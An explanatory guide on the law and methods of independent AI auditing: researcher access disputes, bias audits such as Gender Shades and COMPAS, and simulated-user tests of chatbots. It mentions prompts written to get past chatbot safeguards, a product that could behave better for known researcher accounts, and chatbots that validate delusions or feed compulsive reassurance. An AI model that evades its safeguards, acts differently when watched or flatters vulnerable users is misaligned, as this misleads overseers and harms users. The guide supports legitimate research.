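A further law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers asked for an exemption, and in 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused on the Copyright Office's advice. The reasoning was better news than the result. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, the Office found that Section 1201 does not cover several common techniques in the first place:

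- prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

Breaking encryption to study bias could still be illegal, because the existing exemption for security research may not cover studies of discrimination or inaccuracy. The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law may not cover them either.

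Suppose a researcher poses as a 13-year-old on a chatbot site, the company bans her, and she opens another account. If the site's terms forbid false profiles, she broke them with her first account, though under *Sandvig* that probably isn't a crime. The second account doesn't violate Section 1201, but it is riskier under the anti-hacking law if the company has also written to tell her to stay away. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a firm that kept using Facebook after such a letter, but it is unsettled how much of that ruling survives *Van Buren*. She should see a lawyer before opening the second account, and sooner if the US visa policy might apply to her.

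### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the advertisements that Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements left out most details of how advertisers had chosen their audience. The team published the data it collected on a website called the Ad Observatory.

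That October Facebook told the team to stop and to delete the data, because its terms forbade automated collection. The team carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and others on the project. This also cut them off from CrowdTangle and from the archive's programming interface, which they were using for other research.

Facebook said the extension gathered information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These people were mainly advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' posts or information about their friends. Two days after the closure, the FTC official Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the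 public interest.

Facebook never had to defend its argument in court. A law against suing researchers would not have helped the team either, because the company harmed them by closing accounts.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In the summer of 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports that year about hate speech and misinformation on the network. X argued that the Center had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts, and had violated the anti-hacking law by using another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media. X sought compensation for the loss of advertisers, which it estimated at tens of millions of dollars.

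Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 under a California law that lets defendants quickly end weak lawsuits over public debate. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". X's contract claim was weak on damages because advertisers left over what the reports said, not over the scraping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the institute and other civil liberties groups had urged the court not to let companies use contract law to recover losses that come only from criticism.

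X appealed, arguing that its claims concern "data security" and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one appeal judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. There was no reported decision by early December.

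X has a better argument about the borrowed login than about scraping, because a password is the kind of gate that *Van Buren* described. A research group can easily avoid that risk by paying for its own access, but it would still have to pay to defend itself if sued. This case has lasted more than three years, even though the Center won the first round within eight months.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise by a company, or a rule of law, that good-faith research will not be punished. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that companies promise both not to sue researchers and not to suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. They had reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party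 AI Research* (2025), which summarizes the work, reports that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government made them.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which any firm can adopt. A firm that adopts it promises to waive, on a limited basis, terms of service that would interfere with good-faith research. The firm also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to confirm that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues.

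The definition of good faith covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which is broader than security. The text still leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only systems that the firm owns or controls. A hospital could not authorise tests of a diagnostic model that it licenses from someone else.
- The researcher has to report the work to the firm, so a journalist who goes straight to print may lose the protection.
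- The findings must primarily serve the safety or security of the system or its users. Software that scores job interviews has employers as its users, and a study on behalf of rejected applicants might not qualify.
- There is no explicit promise to keep accounts open.

Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop's article about the launch named no adopters, so a researcher has to check each company's profile before relying on the promise. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to coordinate the timing of publication. The policy would not clearly cover a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it.

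### Access arranged by a regulator

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan by Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, for a public body to arrange access. A national incident-reporting system would show which products most needed an audit. A board would set standards and certify auditors, and the FTC would share its legal access to companies with those auditors. Companies would then no longer choose their own auditors. The plan depends on a willing regulator and on standards that Raji admitted did not yet exist.

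Regulators can get figures that outsiders can't. In February 2026 the British regulator Ofcom demanded data from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged the demands and lost in the High Court in October (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, The Straits Times, 2026). But data that a regulator obtains for its own work does not automatically become available to anyone else.

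Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2023 | Since October 2025 |
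| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Example | Posts, through an interface or by scraping | Reported content or internal moderation rules |

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven criteria that an applicant for internal data must meet, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then challenge the request, ask for changes or go to mediation, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

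Few applicants have got near that stage. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, say that they failed to prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch procedure, but Irish law governed the decision. They now advise treating the application as a legal case brought by a university, with its lawyers and security staff involved from the first day.

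Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns cites in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Some delay is normal for a new procedure, and Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame. Still, a doctoral student with three years of funding could not sensibly plan a thesis around this route.

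The route to public data has given researchers more access, but approval rates differ widely between companies. Bruns, citing other research, reports that TikTok has approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while about three quarters of applications to X fail. X's acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%, according to the Commission's decision of December 2025, cited by Marsh and Seiling. The decision fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process and approved nobody. It later said that three employees worked on applications part-time.

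The decision also states that a platform may not use its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that they do not have to ask permission first. Researchers who scrape in the EU therefore have a defence that those in California lack, although X can still block them until they prove that they are eligible. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave it six months to comply, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). X is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

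### Whether a chatbot is covered

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and has to comply around the turn of the year. Grok's public replies fall under X's duties. A companion chatbot with five million users is exempt from the duties for very large services, however harmful it is, because designation depends on the number of users.

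The easier route covers only public data, so it will yield little about ChatGPT, whose conversations are private. Improving the self-harm estimates would require internal data, such as weekly counts of flagged conversations and the detection system's error rates. The Act lists risks to mental well-being, so the subject qualifies. But the Act has no category for chatbots, and OpenAI could argue that a search engine's duties do not extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not run a search.

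### The companies' reasons

Companies defend limits on researchers' access partly on grounds of privacy, and they have a precedent. In the 2010s the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The privacy argument is weak for public posts because, as Weller pointed out, the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it to customers. But it is strong for chatbot conversations, where people describe illnesses and affairs, and a detailed life story can identify someone even after names are removed. For many questions, a company could run the researcher's analysis itself and release only totals, with someone able to check that it ran the right analysis.

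Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding data. The exact rules of a safety filter could help a competitor or someone trying to evade it, but disclosing a harm rate or the date a model changed gives away very little. European law sensibly requires a platform that objects to a request because of trade secrets or security to propose another way to provide suitable data.

The hardest objection to a safe harbor is that someone who wants instructions for malware can say he is doing research. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they reply that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A published technique can spread to people who would never have found it, and the company may need weeks to fix the flaw. Their better reply is that a safe harbor protects only those who follow its rules. A company could ask researchers to register their test accounts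 and to delay publishing a dangerous technique for a fixed period. But a company that knows which accounts belong to researchers can give them a better-behaved product than everyone else gets. Researchers would therefore need to run some of the same tests from unregistered accounts, and a safe harbor would have to protect those tests too.

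## Testing systems that make decisions about people

Software now matches faces, scores borrowers and ranks job applicants. A researcher who can run such a product, or obtain a record of its past decisions, can compare its outputs with the right answers and find out whether it makes mistakes about some people more often than others. The arithmetic takes minutes, and studies usually go wrong before that, when researchers choose whom to compare, what to accept as the right answer and which errors to count.

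### Designing the test

Researchers should choose which groups to compare based on the harm they suspect. Someone who suspects that a face-matching product fails on dark skin should group people by skin tone rather than census ethnicity, because skin tone is what the camera records. Errors can also be concentrated among people with a particular combination of traits, so researchers should check combinations too. But each split makes the groups smaller. Dividing a sample of 1,000 people by sex, four ethnic groups and three age bands produces 24 groups with about 42 people in each, on average.

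Testers can easily get the right answers for a face-matching product, since a passport photograph belongs to one known person. To check a prediction, they usually need a stand-in for the real outcome, such as an arrest in place of a crime. Neither re-arrest nor a return to prison is necessarily a good measure of reoffending, according to a note in *A comparative user study of human predictions in…*. Many crimes lead to neither, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Decisions can also prevent testers from seeing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a prisoner who is not released has no chance to reoffend outside. Outcome records therefore mostly cover people the system favoured.

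Sometimes an auditor does not have the system's outputs. European data protection law lets people request the data an organisation holds about them, and *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum) suggests that volunteers use this right and pass the data to an auditor.

For a system that flags people, a study should report at least these measures:

- the false positive rate (FPR): of the people without the trait, the share whom the system flags
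- the false negative rate (FNR): of the people with the trait, the share whom it misses
- the positive predictive value (PPV): another name for precision, the share of its flags that are right

False positive and false negative rates have different denominators, so "a 20% error rate" means little until the reader knows 20% of whom. A welfare office that stops payments to people flagged for fraud should worry most about false positives, while a hospital screening for cancer should worry most about false negatives.

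The gap between two groups can be a difference or a ratio, and it is best to give both, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 20% to 40% are both a doubling. The margin for one group's error rate comes from the same formula as the margin for the Grok images. For the gap between two separate groups, the 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Here n is the number of people in the measure's denominator, which may be far smaller than the number in the whole study. Both formulas become unreliable when a group has fewer than about ten errors.

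### Gender Shades

The best-known test of this kind is old, but its design is still worth copying. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018).

The photographs researchers normally used for such tests were unsuitable. In one US government collection, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They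 and another annotator inferred gender from names, titles and appearance.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Darker-skinned women (271) | Darker-skinned men (318) | Lighter-skinned women (296) | Lighter-skinned men (385) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

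Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and 61% to 72% of the errors. An overall error rate would not have shown this, especially one calculated from the older photographs. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall rate on the government collection would have been about 5%, because that collection contained so few darker-skinned women.

For IBM's darker-skinned women, p is 0.347 and n is 271:

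0.347 ± 1.96 × √(0.347 × 0.653 / 271) = 0.347 ± 0.057

The interval runs from 29.0% to 40.4%. For lighter-skinned men, IBM's 0.3% is one error in 385 faces, and the same formula gives an impossible lower limit of −0.2%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate when errors are rare, gives 0.05% to 1.5%. The gap between the two groups is 34.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 29 to 40, which is too large to be explained by chance. The 0.2-point difference between Face++ and IBM, however, is too small to justify ranking Face++ higher.

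Besides chance, photograph quality could explain the difference in error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and made no errors on anyone else. This is good evidence that the photographs were not the main cause, though only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and no errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. Buolamwini and Gebru also warn that skin tone itself may not be the cause, since it can correlate with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

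The paper's main table also seems to swap the labels for two of its measures. It describes the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make the figure for women the share of faces labelled female that were really male. But the overall rates only come out right if that figure is the share of women whom the product called men, as in the table above. This doesn't change the finding, but someone who copied the definition along with the number would describe the number wrongly.

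Formal portraits are easy to classify, so errors on ordinary snapshots were probably more common. Police use face recognition to match two photographs of the same person. The study did not test this, so it can't establish how often a false match leads to a wrongful arrest. The companies have since changed their products, so the 34.7% figure should not be used to describe anything on sale today.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fair measures

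The COMPAS tool rates defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. They matched the scores to later arrests and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years.

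| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| High score, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** (share arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

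ProPublica stressed the false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants with high scores and 59% of white defendants with high scores were arrested again.

The results of applying the gap formula support both sides. False positive rates differ by 21 points, with an interval of 18 to 25, and positive predictive values differ by 4 points, with an interval from about zero to 8.

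Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained in 2017 how both could be right. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will be arrested again. The tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. If a share PPV of all its flags are correct, then for every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1−p)N people who will not be arrested again gives the false positive rate:

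FPR = (p/(1−p)) × ((1−PPV)/PPV) × (1−FNR)

With ProPublica's counts, this is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants, which matches the table.

When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate across groups. Suppose a tool treats the groups identically in Northpointe's sense, with a PPV of 60% for each, and also misses the same share of reoffenders in each, with an FNR of 35%. The difference in base rates still produces false positive rates of 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Adjusting the tool could bring both false positive rates to 35%, with the FNR still at 35%, but then 66% of the flagged Black defendants would be arrested again and only 55% of the flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have reason to read the same score differently according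 to race.

The choice of which error rate to emphasize depends on whose concerns come first. A judge who reads a score wants to know how many people with that score will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway. When a flag can help keep someone in jail, a study should lead with the false positive rate, because the person wrongly flagged is the one harmed. It should also report the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group so that readers with other priorities can calculate other measures.

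Chouldechova's result doesn't determine the size of the gap, so it doesn't prove that the gap is nobody's fault, as companies sometimes suggest. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 80%, the false positive rates would be 17% and 11%, instead of 18 points apart. It may not have been possible to build such a tool. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, at roughly 67% against 65%. A comparison with a simple formula is worth making in any study of this kind, because it shows what the commercial product adds.

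The base rates are open to dispute. They count arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the racial difference in base rates comes from policing. The economist Matias Barenstein also showed in 2019 that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year limit only to people who were not arrested again, so it dropped some of them while keeping comparable people who were. Correcting this lowers the overall share arrested again from 45% to about 36%. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within only one of those two groups, but it lowers the positive predictive values. The scores date from 2013 and 2014, and courts elsewhere may use other versions and cut-offs.

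### When the system predicts the wrong thing

COMPAS's critics and defenders at least agreed on what the tool was supposed to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study of medical software that had been built to predict the wrong thing.

American hospitals used the software to choose patients with serious health needs for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an audit of how well the software predicted cost would have found little wrong.

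The researchers instead compared how ill the patients were. At the score above which the software automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers also trained models on the same patients but changed what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the models predicted cost, and 27% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the problem came from the choice of what to predict.

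The test was possible only because the team had internal data from one hospital: the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients would not have known that a score existed, and two patients comparing their experiences could not have distinguished a biased score from a doctor's judgment. The developer later found the same pattern in national data on 3.7 million patients, so it was not limited to that hospital. Outsiders without such access can still often learn what a system predicts from sales brochures and public contracts. If a product sold to find the people in greatest need predicts spending, clicks or past decisions by managers instead, that is a good reason to ask for the records.

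### Audits led by the people affected

Eticas, a Spanish organisation founded by Gemma Galdon-Clavell, has developed a way for people affected by a system to help test it. Its 2026 guide draws on seven use cases in four countries, according to Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*. Community groups help to choose the system, explain how it works from day to day, recruit volunteers and decide what the results are for. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise auditors to match a study's scope to planned action, such as a lawsuit. This makes the results more useful, but a planned lawsuit adds to a campaign group's usual incentive to find harm. The group can reduce suspicion by publishing its comparison groups, its error measure and the result it would accept as showing no harm before it collects any data.

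#### A parole algorithm in Catalonia

The RisCanvi algorithm rates prisoners in Catalonia on 43 risk factors and classifies them as high, medium or low risk. Judges see the result when they consider parole. A Catalan official confirmed in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that no outsider had audited it in its first eleven years.

Eticas based the statistics in its audit of RisCanvi on public data about 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*. Accounts of the audit often mention 7,713 people, but that is the number whose cases RisCanvi directly affected as of 2022, not the sample size. Eticas also interviewed prisoners, lawyers, psychologists and others who worked with the system. Irídia, a civil rights group, helped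 Eticas find these people and win their trust.

The interviews provide the stronger evidence. Prisoners knew very little about a score that could affect their release, and prison staff told Eticas that they did not know how the system worked and did not feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* also reports that staff change the result in fewer than 5% of cases. The interviews suggest that many staff defer to the system, although the low rate alone could also mean that they think the scores are sound.

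Eticas also concluded that RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair, but the evidence for this is weaker because Eticas had to work with proxy data. A larger sample would not have fixed that, and with 3,600 people, the margin of error due to chance on any percentage is already at most 1.6 points. RisCanvi has also changed substantially since 2015, according to Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose team developed it. He has an interest in defending it, but the objection is fair.

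Another Spanish firm, Dribia, had access to justice ministry data for 2015 to 2020. Desmarais reports that it found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that RisCanvi failed to identify the risk of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison, and underestimated the risk that women and young people would harm themselves. Dribia's findings are the better guide to error rates because it had this data, but Eticas learned more about how people use the scores.

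Eticas's own web page about the audit could also mislead readers, because two of its headline figures, "12% applications analyzed" and "35% sell the data", come from an unrelated study of period-tracking apps.

#### Down syndrome and the price of insurance

Azul, an online assistant from the insurer Zurich in Spain, estimated customers' age, body mass index and smoking status through a webcam and quoted a price for life insurance. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) compared Azul's estimates for 20 people with Down syndrome, recruited by the local association Cedown Jerez, with its estimates for 20 people without the condition. All 40 participants were between 19 and 32.

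Azul's age estimates were wrong by an average of 7.19 years for people with Down syndrome and 4.45 years for people without it. It estimated that a 24-year-old woman was 8 and a 23-year-old woman was 5. These two cases are enough to prove that the product could make absurd errors.

Almost every broader claim needs a margin of error. Only eight women with Down syndrome took part, and a result of two out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 65%. Eticas nevertheless describes a "deep-seated gender bias". The 2.7-year gap between the two groups is also uncertain. If individual errors varied by about five years around each average, which is a plausible assumption, the margin would be 3.1 years either way, so the true gap could be zero. The groups also differed in ways besides Down syndrome. Eight people in the comparison group smoked, compared with one in the group with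 Down syndrome, and people with Down syndrome had a much wider range of body weights.

Eticas also did not show that anybody paid more. Participants saved the page showing their price, but Eticas compared only ages and body mass index in its findings and inferred the effect on premiums. Customers could check Azul's estimates before they saw a price, and an underestimated age would normally make life insurance cheaper.

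Several numbers in the report don't fit together:

- The summary prints the average errors as percentages, although they are years.
- It gives errors of −14 to +21 years for people with Down syndrome, but taking a 23-year-old for 5 is an error of −18. If the signs are the wrong way round, the claim that Azul tended to overestimate this group's ages may be too.
- In a separate test of the open-source software DeepFace, it gives 97.4% accuracy in classifying gender for people without Down syndrome, but also reports that the software recognised only 80% of the women as women. Both can be true only if women were at most 13% of the sample. The 97.4% closely matches an accuracy figure that Eticas quotes for the software in general, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place.

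The DeepFace test also had a design problem. Its comparison photographs showed famous people, and the software was trained on photographs of celebrities. The training data may therefore have included some of the same people, which would exaggerate the software's difficulty with people who have Down syndrome.

#### Taxis in Roma neighbourhoods

Eticas has also studied whether ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Bolt give worse prices or service in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. The main obstacle was finding the neighbourhoods, because many settlements are informal and official records don't show them. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own map. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues described this design in January 2025, before the audit was finished. They gave no sample size or results, so their description is useful as an example of method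 but doesn't yet provide evidence of harm.

To be convincing, such a study needs a fair comparison, because many of the settlements lie at the edge of a city, where anyone may wait longer for a car. Researchers could pair each settlement with another neighbourhood at a similar distance from the centre and request journeys of the same length from both in the same minute. If 10% of requests failed in the comparison neighbourhoods and 15% in the Roma ones, they would need about 700 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule of thumb is n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d² per group, where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference between the two rates. They would need more if they made many requests on the same evening, because one football match could affect them all.

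Partners who contribute knowledge to a test can also have a stake in its results. Eticas worked with groups from the taxi industry on its earlier study of Uber, Cabify and Bolt, *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024), even though taxis compete with those companies. Independent tests are rare in much of the world. The Eticas Foundation counts fewer than 20 published in the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

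### A checklist of errors

| Error | How it shows in a report | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides a group | One accuracy figure for everyone | Error rates and counts for each group |
| The groups are too small | Percentages without the number of people | The 95% interval, using the right denominator |
| The measure is unclear | "Error rate" with no "out of whom" | Whether the four counts reproduce it |
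| One side's measure appears alone | Only false positives, or only predictive value | The base rates and the other measures |
| The stand-in is poor | "Reoffending" means arrest, or "need" means cost | How the study defines the outcome |
| Outcomes are missing for rejected people | Results only for borrowers or released prisoners | What is known about everyone else |
| Follow-up is unequal | People join or leave the data on different dates | Whether the same time limit applies to all |
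| The groups differ in other ways | One group has worse photographs or is older | Whether the gap remains among similar people |
| Many tests, one striking result | A single odd subgroup makes the headline | How many were tried: with 20 and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% |
| The software has seen the test data | Famous faces or a well-known public dataset | What the developer used for training |
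| The version is out of date | No test dates or version numbers | Whether the product has changed since |

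## Testing chatbots with simulated users

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its answer can depend on the user's age, the account's settings and the conversation so far. Outsiders therefore test chatbots with simulated users, which are test accounts or scripts that imitate a specific kind of person, such as a 13-year-old.

Four recent tests show how much the designs vary. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) assesses the version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that OpenAI launched on 18 August. It comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), later published in Nature Medicine, tested nine models on simulated users with psychiatric problems. The research organisation Transluce reported a similar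 but much larger test in August. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with real conversations. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that did well in the comparison.

| | Size | Length of exchanges | What they tested | Who graded | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Over 4,000 prompts | From under five minutes to over an hour | ChatGPT accounts | Testers and clinicians | Before and after the launch |
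| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 810 conversations | Up to 10 messages and replies | Nine models, through a programming interface | A model, with checks by a second model and a psychiatrist | Models and kinds of user |
| Transluce | Over 50,000 conversations | About 20 messages on average | 77 model variants, mostly through interfaces | Models, with checks by people | Developers, versions, and app against interface |
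| Stamatis and colleagues | About 66,000 test replies and 20,000 real conversations | Single prompts and scripts of up to 11 turns | Ash and several OpenAI models, through interfaces | A model, and psychologists for some real conversations | Test prompts against real use |

### Building the user and the conversation

The first step is to define who the user is and what they want. Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 profiles by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly got safe replies, but not when they wanted approval for something risky or came to depend on the chatbot. The researchers would have missed this if they had used only one profile per condition.

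Next, somebody has to write the user's side of the conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute used the same prompts before and after the launch, which makes the replies comparable. But in a long exchange, a prewritten message may not fit what the chatbot has just said. Weilnhammer and colleagues instead had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the user and react to each reply. They told it to find out whether the chatbot would go along with the user's thinking, so it probably pushed harder than most people would. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations to make its 157 simulated users more lifelike, though it designed many of them as difficult cases.

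Some harms only show up over several messages. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle was contaminated, and the chatbot says not to worry. The relief is brief, so the person asks again, and each reassurance strengthens the habit. A grader who saw any one of those replies alone might approve of it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that replies became more worrying on average as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The true rise may be steeper, because the simulated user could end a conversation once the chatbot had failed, so the longest conversations included more in which it had responded well. However, the simulated user may have made more extreme requests in later messages, so length alone may not explain the rise.

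Researchers also have to fix and record the account's age, subscription, country, memory and safety settings, the date, and the model version. The Institute left nearly everything at the default, which is what most families would have. Transluce, which had special access from three developers, found that apps were not generally safer than the programming interface, apart from the banners they show with details of crisis services. This makes interface tests of recent models more believable. The finding may not hold for older models such as GPT-4o, which Transluce could no longer test in an app.

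### How many repeats

If a chatbot fails on a prompt 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three runs will show no failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs about 3/p runs, where p is the failure rate. That is 30 runs for a 10% failure rate and 300 for 1%. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each profile three times per model, which was enough to compare averages over many profiles but too few to rule out a rare failure by any particular model with a particular kind of user.

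But repeating prompts does not make up for having too few of them. Stamatis and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 six questions about suicide that clinicians had rated the most dangerous to answer, 100 times each. The model answered directly 82 times out of 600 (13.7%), and 81 of those answers were to the same question. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives a margin of error of under three percentage points, but another six questions could easily have produced 0% or 30%. A study should therefore report the result for each prompt and calculate its margin of error from the variation between prompts.

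### Grading the replies

Graders agree more easily on specific questions than on whether a reply is "harmful". For the Institute's assessment, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then checked whether each reply named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional or mentioned a general medical resource. The Institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed, which is a weakness in a study with thousands of judgments.

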